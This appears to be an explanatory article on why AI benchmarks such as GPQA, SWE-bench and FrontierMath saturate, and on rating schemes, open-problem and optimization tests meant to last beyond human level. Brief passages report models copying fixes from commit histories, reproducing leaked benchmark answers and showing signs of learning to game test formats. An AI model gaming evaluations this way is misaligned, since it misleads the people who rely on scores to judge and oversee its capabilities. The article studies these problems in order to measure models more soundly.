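# Benchmarks that do not saturate at human level: competition, model-made tasks, compression and economic measures

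## What it means for a benchmark to saturate

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the systems that attempt them. Developers use benchmarks to show that a new model improves on the last one, customers use them to choose between products, and some policymakers now draw on them too. All of these uses depend on better systems getting noticeably higher scores. A benchmark saturates when the best systems all score near the top of the scale, so that their scores no longer show which is better. Many well-known benchmarks saturate within a few years of publication, and lately within months. The usual response is to write harder questions, but this becomes difficult once the systems outperform the question writers in the subject.

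The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 went through most of this cycle in nine months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, 110 of them private, played on a grid of coloured cells. The players are agents, meaning models that act over many steps rather than only answer a question. They have to discover each game's rules and goal by trial and error. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists scores for four leading models at release, ranging from 0.1% to 0.5%.

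OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in late July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. By September a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives December scores with adapters of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark is saturated under these conditions, because a better model could only tie with GPT-6.2 Astra. It still ranks models clearly when they use the standard software, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%.

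The scoring rule contributes to this. ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The Foundation had ten members of the public play each game, ranked those who finished a level by the number of actions they took, and used the upper-median player (the third of five finishers, say) as the baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual interface for such agents, gives the score for a level as (h/a)², up to a limit of 1.15, where h is the number of actions the baseline player took and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. An agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline reaches the limit, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

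The limit stops a single accidental shortcut, such as a 2-action solution to a 20-action level, from swamping the average for the whole game. But it also hides differences between strong players. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a run in which an agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels and hit the limit on 62% of those it completed. Because two runs with equal scores can differ a good deal in efficiency, *VISTA* reports total action counts next to the official score.

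### Three things called saturation

People use the word for three different events, and the differences matter when a headline announces that a test "has fallen".

Some researchers call a benchmark saturated when a model reaches the human baseline, but that baseline depends on which humans took the test. The ARC Prize Foundation states that people can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. An ordinary player might well fail several. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts at about 90% in their own fields, but no single person would come close to that score across its more than a hundred subjects. A more serious problem with this definition is that a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they pass people. For example, if one model takes half as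 many actions as the human baseline and another takes a third as many, counting actions still shows a difference between them.

Some people call a benchmark saturated when models have reached the maximum score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes saturation as leading models quickly achieving near-perfect scores. This is closer to the real problem, which is that the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models, but that can happen well below a perfect score.

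*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's power to separate the top models with statistical reliability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and two models each answer about 95% of them correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. A gap of less than about 6 points could easily be luck. A perfect model would score only about 5 points higher than these two, so even it would barely stand out.

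From here on, "saturation" means the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best systems, since this is the failure that matters for measurement. Akhtar and colleagues add the condition that the top scores must also lie near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow, and otherwise call it stagnation. In March 2026, for example, four models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Their scores were close together but near the bottom, and the benchmark began to separate models as soon as some of them improved. If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, saturation may simply mean that the models have mastered the task.

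Outsiders can often tell that a benchmark has saturated because developers stop reporting scores on it. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was once a standard entry in model announcements, but several models now score above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU scores for them. It also warns against reading too much into the omission, because a developer can drop a test to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison.

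### Where ceilings come from

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it can give, or the highest meaningful score once faulty items are allowed for. A percentage of correct answers, for example, cannot exceed 100. How soon models reach the ceiling depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% when single attempts were counted, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they got credit only for consistent success across a family. The stricter rule left more room below the ceiling on the same prompts, though its maximum is also 100%.

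Mistakes in a benchmark lower its real ceiling below the nominal one. Most question-and-answer tests rely on an answer key, a list of reference answers used to mark responses. (ARC-AGI-3 needs none, since the game program detects whether a level is complete.) When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports an audit by the research laboratory FutureHouse of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, and the rest depended on interpretation. By these figures, a scientist who knew every true answer would score at most about 70% on that part of the exam.

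Ríos traces the errors to the way the exam's makers chose their questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), they tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This filter makes the exam harder, but it easily lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the makers deleted errors flagged by the public before finalizing the question set in April 2025. Another group later produced *HLE-Verified*, a corrected version on which seven models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. These gains are larger than many of the score gaps developers compete over.

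The hardest limit to remove comes from the people who write the test. They can usually set only problems that they, or someone they can consult, know how to solve, and they can mark only answers that they can check. ARC-AGI-3 has this limit by design, because the Foundation admitted a game only if at least two of its ten testers could finish it, and sent the others back to their developers for changes. Humanity's Last Exam raises the limit by recruiting nearly a thousand specialists, but someone must still know the answer to each question. The limit is looser where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, someone who could not factorise a large number can still check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the primes.

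Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can bring models closer to a benchmark's maximum score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. The ARC Prize Foundation found a hint of it on its earlier puzzles, where numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but does not prove that it had seen the private test items. The Foundation also suspects that developers have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. Keeping the test items secret offers little protection against this.

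### Ratings in place of percentages

Several of the proposals for escaping these ceilings replace the percentage with a rating. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess, is a number fitted to wins and losses so that the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If A has the rating E_A and B has the rating E_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

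When A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A wins with probability 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength between competitors. Equivalently, if each competitor has a positive number s = 10^(E/400), A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). To rate AI models, an evaluator collects many pairwise results and finds the ratings that make those results most probable. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which an AI judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one. The company fits ratings to these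 verdicts with a variant of Bradley-Terry that also accounts for the quality of the judge.

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, since the formula uses only differences between ratings. Comparing ratings from different dates therefore requires an anchor, a system or task whose rating is held fixed. For the office-work test, Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The scale has no upper limit, but 100 points may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. Converting ratings to another scale can also reintroduce a limit. To include the ratings from a second test in its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result at 1, so every model rated above 2500 would contribute the same amount. The company reserves the right to change those limits as models improve.

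A fixed test fits the same framework if each task counts as an opponent. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, gives each solver an ability E and each task a difficulty D on one scale:

P(solver succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − E)/400))

A solver rated 1600 has a 64% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1500, the same chance it would have against a player rated 1500. (Textbooks usually write the formula with powers of e, which only changes the size of the unit.) The formula is fitted to a table of solvers against tasks, with each filled cell marked right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is such a table, with 19 models, 1,792 questions and 39% of the cells filled. Despite the empty cells, the fit can estimate a solver's ability from whichever tasks it attempted, provided that the results link the solvers and tasks together.

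The Rasch formula also shows why saturation comes on so abruptly. If two solvers are 400 points apart and the tasks lie midway between them in difficulty, the stronger solver gets 76% right and the weaker 24%. If both solvers then improve by 1,000 points and the tasks stay the same, the scores become 99.9% and 99.0%. The difference in ability is still 400 points, but on a test of 1,000 questions it amounts to nine answers, and a handful of errors in the answer key could hide it. If a solver gets everything right, the fit gives no finite estimate of its ability, because a higher ability would always explain the results better. The same is true of an undefeated player, so rating a player or solver requires opponents that sometimes beat it or tasks it sometimes fails.

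Tasks that every top model solves don't help rank those models, and evaluators have begun to remove them. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 problems from a 70-problem physics test, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. This restores some of the difference between the models' scores until they can solve the remaining 40 as well.

### What a measure needs above human level

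A measure must meet three requirements to stay valid above human level. It must have no built-in maximum, or at least none that the best systems will soon reach. It must have a way to settle who was right without relying on an expert who already knows the answer. Its score must also be linked to something people care about, because a higher score is of little use if nobody can say what follows from it.

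Each proposal makes a different trade-off between room for improvement, reliable scoring and usefulness. In a game between models, opponents can keep improving and the rules determine the winner, but skill at the game may be of little use elsewhere. Tasks that models set for each other can cover almost anything, including useful work, and can get harder as the models improve, but a model may have to judge which answers are correct. Compression can be scored by file length without a judge, but it is hard to say what practical difference a slightly shorter file makes. Paid work is something people already value, but its quality is hard to judge when the customer understands less of it than the system that did it.

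## Why GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath saturate

GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath test science, programming and mathematics, respectively. When they came out, the best models scored 39% on GPQA and under 2% on SWE-bench and FrontierMath. Within three years, leading models scored above 90% on GPQA, the checked version of SWE-bench and FrontierMath's hardest tier. Scores rose partly because models improved and partly because of leaked answers, faulty tasks and training aimed at the tests, in proportions that differ between benchmarks.

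### What the tests ask and how models score

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or nearly had a doctorate wrote the questions, other specialists checked them, and skilled outsiders tried to answer them with unrestricted web access. Most evaluators now use only the Diamond subset. According to the leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it has 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong, and PhD-level experts score 69.7% on it.

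GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 92% (Gülen, 2025). The score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists six models between 92.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra). That gap of 3.4 points is about seven questions and could be luck, since its standard error is 2.3 points. Refusals can now affect a model's score more than its knowledge does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against dangerous uses of biology, scored 93% when an older model answered the questions it declined, and below 60% when refusals counted as failures.

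SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its code must then pass a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, and others check that nothing else broke. Developers had already solved every issue, and their solutions serve as the reference, but the benchmark has no human baseline in the usual sense.

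Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a more reliable test. The best score on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 95%.

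FrontierMath is harder than GPQA or SWE-bench. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its original problems for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives working times instead of a human score: several hours for a researcher in the right field on a typical problem, and several days on the hardest.

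The first models tested on FrontierMath, in late 2024, solved under 2% of it. A year later GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, after Epoch AI had corrected the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. The next-best model in OpenAI's table solved 36, but with so few problems, chance could explain the gap.

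### Faulty tasks

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, so OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate issues, but the description mentions only one.

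About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that did exactly what the descriptions ask would therefore reach only about 84%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, which requires passing many tests that reject correct solutions. A model can pass these by remembering the original fix or by guessing what the developers would have done. OpenAI had already noticed GPT-5.2 solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it.

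OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, also takes its tasks from the history of real projects, but they are longer. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that AI agents working with a researcher had judged 27% of the tasks broken, and a panel of software engineers 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

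Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise models' scores, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. But even a model that passed all of those tasks, and every task the engineers considered sound, would score only 75%. The other five points must come from tasks broken in some other way. A model could get them by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes.

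FrontierMath also had errors, far more than its makers thought. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the earlier estimate as 7% to 10% of problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, and Epoch AI's June release corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. These errors mostly hid progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a fault in the grading program had distorted the scores on a problem that GPT-5 Pro and several configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved.

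### Leaked answers and familiar formats

SWE-bench is especially open to contamination because its issues and their fixes are on public websites that model developers use for training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw it out without revealing too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks affected, so the experiment proves contamination but doesn't show how much it raises scores.

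Comparing scores on old and new tasks of the same kind gives a better estimate of how much contamination raises scores. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On flaws from June to August 2026, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But GPT-6 Astra's lead on the new flaws, which is proportionally much larger than its lead on the old ones, is hard to attribute to memorization.

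Training aimed at a test's format is harder to detect because it leaves no copied answers. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one SWE-bench task included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This suggests the model had learned how such tasks are scored, though it could have learned that from ordinary programming.

Results on DeepSWE hint at the same thing. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as the new coding test closest in purpose to SWE-bench, with 113 problems that people wrote from scratch. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE by 70% to 58%, but Claude Opus 4.8 had beaten GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro by 69% to 59%. If both tests mainly measured general programming skill, the order should not reverse by such margins. The reversal could be due to format-specific training, faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or differences in the software that ran the models.

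### Real gains

The case for real improvement is strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems and solutions makes a high score by one of its models look suspicious, but GPT-5 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that over two runs, the model solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Anthropic has no such access, and its models went from below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 to 88% by the summer. The corrections to the benchmark account for some of that jump, though they changed or removed only 19 of the tier's 50 problems.

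Models have also produced mathematics for which no answer key existed. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. Leaks are therefore probably not the only reason test scores rise. Evaluations at the research group METR indicate that models are also improving fast at the skills involved in AI research, and that this improvement is becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

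### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the causes of saturation statistically. They collected 60 text-only benchmarks, many of them from the evaluation reports of major developers, and studied 14 properties related to saturation, including age, size and the way the makers had gathered the questions. For each benchmark they took the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, both as fractions. With n questions, the saturation index S is

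SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R compares the spread of the top five models' scores with the noise. S is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the spread grows. For GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's September table gives s₁ = 0.960 and s₅ = 0.937. The square root of 198 is about 14.1, so SE is 0.083, R is 0.28 and S is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

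The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on a debatable choice. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but the index divides by √n, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. Using n would lower the index wherever the scores differ. The benchmarks would stay in much the same order (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18% would stay in the same saturation band (the study has five).

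The index also measures only how close together the scores are. By this formula, DeepSWE's current version gets 0.95, higher than GPQA Diamond, although the best model still fails a quarter of its tasks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best model has only one problem left to solve, but the benchmark gets 0.18 because the fifth-best model is far behind.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks with more questions resisted saturation better. Expert-curated benchmarks also resisted it better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older overall, so the effects of age and expert curation are hard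 to separate. Using free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no difference.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference either. This is surprising because people usually blame saturation on models memorising leaked questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time. With so few private benchmarks, finding no difference is only weak evidence that privacy doesn't help, just as finding all four unsaturated would have been weak evidence that it does.

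FrontierMath points the same way, since nearly all its problems are private and Tier 4 scores still rose from 13% to 97.6% in about a year. Models can still improve at the subject or practise on similar questions when a test is private, but their high scores are easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to have reached 88% on private mathematics problems through memorisation, which could explain a good part of its 95% on SWE-bench Verified. If so, contamination affects what scores mean more than how long tests last, and a benchmark free of it would still saturate.

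### The price of harder questions

Large tests take longer to saturate, but difficult questions are expensive to produce, so the hardest tests tend to be small. Engineers did more than 5,000 individual reviews to choose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and at least 800 more to find the remaining faults. FrontierMath Tier 4 began with 50 problems and now has 43. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) is optimistic about new kinds of benchmark but notes that they take more time and money to make.

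DeepSWE, for example, soon stopped separating the best models. When it was new, models from three leading developers scored 70%, 58% and 5%. In OpenAI's September table, six models score between 67.4% and 74.1%. The benchmark has 113 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points between the highest and lowest scores is too small to be reliable.

Evaluators now replace tests often. Artificial Analysis has a legacy list of 14 retired tests, including GPQA Diamond, the broad exam MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Others, such as FrontierCode 1.1, are on the list because a newer version replaced them. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists sections on SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, but none on GPQA or SWE-bench Verified.

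Humanity's Last Exam is also on the legacy list, although models are still far from full marks. With tools such as web search, the four models in OpenAI's table score between 57.2% and 65.0%. Many answers in the original key were wrong or disputed, so it was never clear how much higher a better model could score. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The same update raised the share of the index that rests on private tests or held-out answers to 60%. That should make the scores more trustworthy, but FrontierMath's record gives little reason to expect the new tests to last longer.

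### Questions that people can already answer

Epoch AI says the classic reasoning benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath all fit this description fairly closely. In each, someone knew the answer before any model was tested. A chemist had written down the right option, a programmer had fixed the bug, or a mathematician had worked out the number.

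This makes scoring easy, but it also causes these tests to saturate. The answers can leak or be wrong, and because the set of questions is fixed, developers can keep working on the same questions until few remain unsolved. Secrecy and careful checking help with leaks and errors, but the tests are still limited by what their writers know. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one part of the recipe, and its FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions without known answers.

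## The case for fixed tests aimed above human ability

Epoch AI sees no reason to give up on fixed tests, even though its FrontierMath saturated within two years. It treats saturation as a problem that money and ingenuity can solve, because test makers began with the questions that were cheapest to write and mark, and anyone willing to pay for harder ones can still get them. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, offers a rule of thumb in an Epoch AI podcast that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still fails, the task can be turned into a benchmark.

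Epoch AI suggests giving up one part of the old recipe, which could be the text-only format, the short tasks, the easy marking or the superiority of human experts. To go beyond text, its staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, though people can probably do the task in well under half an hour. For work that is hard to mark, Epoch AI suggests using the judges who already mark people's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions.

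MirrorCode, a programming test that Epoch AI developed with METR, has longer tasks. A model gets an existing program's documentation and a runnable copy, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The test makers can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program. The range runs from ten-line utilities to, in principle, the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

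But people have already done all of these tasks, so the tests don't reach beyond human ability. Two other designs do, one using problems that nobody has solved and the other scoring solutions by how good they are, with no pass mark.

### Unsolved problems that a program can check

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a working mathematician proposes each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges its importance. The highest of four tiers, "breakthrough", is for results that a typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their own field. Each problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The proposer also writes a verifier, a program that checks solutions, and Epoch AI tests it on variants of the problem that people have already solved.

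One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Checking a proposed matrix means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications and which a laptop can do quickly. Finding the matrix is far harder, because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid. Order 668 had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005, when two mathematicians found a matrix of order 428.

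Other problems require a method that works at every size, which no program can test completely. In Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure*, solvers must write a Python function that takes a number n and produces a polynomial of degree above n. Every coefficient must be 1 or −1, and the normalized Mahler measure, a kind of average size, must exceed 0.97. The record is 0.954 and the maximum is 1. The verifier runs the function on a sample of values of n up to 500,000, with five minutes for each, so a pass is strong evidence of a general method but not a proof.

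The pilot version came out in January 2026 with 14 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the easier variants but showed little promise on the real problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as unsolved and stopped trying to solve it.

By the end of July the list had grown to 50 problems, and at least three were solved in August. One was the order-668 Hadamard matrix, which Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, found with two other people and Claude. He posted it on X, along with matrices for every other missing order up to 2000 (Nechita 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*). Huang and colleagues, also working with AI, solved a problem in the second-highest tier by finding a polynomial whose symmetry group is M23. The third solution was a record-breaking elliptic curve. Epoch AI had earlier announced the solution of a 2019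 conjecture in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, but later decided that the problem was not notable enough and removed it.

Checking these solutions was easier than deciding who deserved the credit. A coauthor of the M23 result said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions precisely. Epoch AI first recorded that problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

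Once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem. If one model solves a problem in August, a model released in September can't be tested on it, which is why the benchmark has no percentage scores. The benchmark can show that AI is able to solve problems of a certain importance, but it can't rank models.

Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Daniel Litt, a member of the editorial board, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated, because a long spell without new solutions could mean either that the models are stuck or that only impossible problems remain.

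Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) brings back percentage scores by giving every model the same problems and the same budget. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of AI solutions fall short of a systematic study, and that the benchmark fills this gap.

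According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and four other models solved none. GPT-6 Astra had nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the new test left it much more room to improve. Extra attempts, many with larger budgets, raised its total to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures, a quarter of the test. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an October 6 release of results from an internal model. Future models may be trained on these proofs. Epoch AI addresses this by comparing such models only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoffs, which leaves fewer problems for the comparison.

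### Scores without a pass mark

Epoch AI's other route past human ability is optimization, where a solution can be better or worse and not just right or wrong. It gives three examples:

- AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. The score for a task is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program.
- In ALE-bench, models write programs that search for good solutions to problems such as scheduling and routing. The problems come from programming contests, so human contestants provide the comparison.
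- PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can post-train a small language model, meaning turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and answers questions. The human reference is 51.1%, the average score of the versions that the models' own developers trained, and Epoch AI sees no reason to stop there.

PostTrainBench has less room above human level than the other two because its score is an average over ordinary tests and can't exceed 100%, while a speed-up has no such maximum. Suppose the reference program takes 10 seconds and the best program by a human expert takes 2. The expert's speed-up is 10/2, or 5. A model whose program takes 1 second gets 10, and one whose program takes half a second gets 20. A test that only required models to match the expert would give both full marks, even though one program is twice as fast as the other. To measure the speed-up,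 the evaluator needs only a clock and a way to check the output.

But there is still a fastest possible program. If it takes 0.4 seconds, no speed-up can exceed 25, and the models' scores will bunch together as they approach that limit. The limit is usually unknown, so when scores stop rising it is hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or the task has no room left for improvement.

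Averaging over many tasks can create another limit. A single 1,000-fold speed-up would dominate an ordinary average even if the model achieved nothing on the other 99 tasks. The harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speed-up, avoids this. But if half the programs are already as fast as they can be, the harmonic mean stays below 2 however much the model speeds up the rest.

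Experts can be wrong about where a limit lies. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for classic algorithms, now lists a method from OpenAI's October release that multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n(log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) steps. Many computer scientists had suspected that no method could take fewer than about n log n steps. The reduction is far too small to notice on any real computer, so an open-ended score can keep improving after the gains stop being useful.

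A fixed test aimed above human ability also becomes harder to interpret once models pass the human record. In Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, the task was to find a curve of rank at least 30, where rank measures how rich the curve's rational solutions are. The record was 29. Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with an internal Claude model, produced a curve of rank at least 30 on August 20 and one of at least 31 three days later. Epoch AI counts such a problem as solved when the original record is beaten. Mathematicians have put much less effort into beating the new record, so it is less clear what beating it would show.

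### Whether money can keep tests ahead

Harder tests cost more to make. Anson Ho, who hosts the podcast, presents his guests with the pessimists' argument that test makers now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that last a year or two. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, agrees that costs will rise but suspects that the benefits will keep pace, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other test were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggests measuring the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

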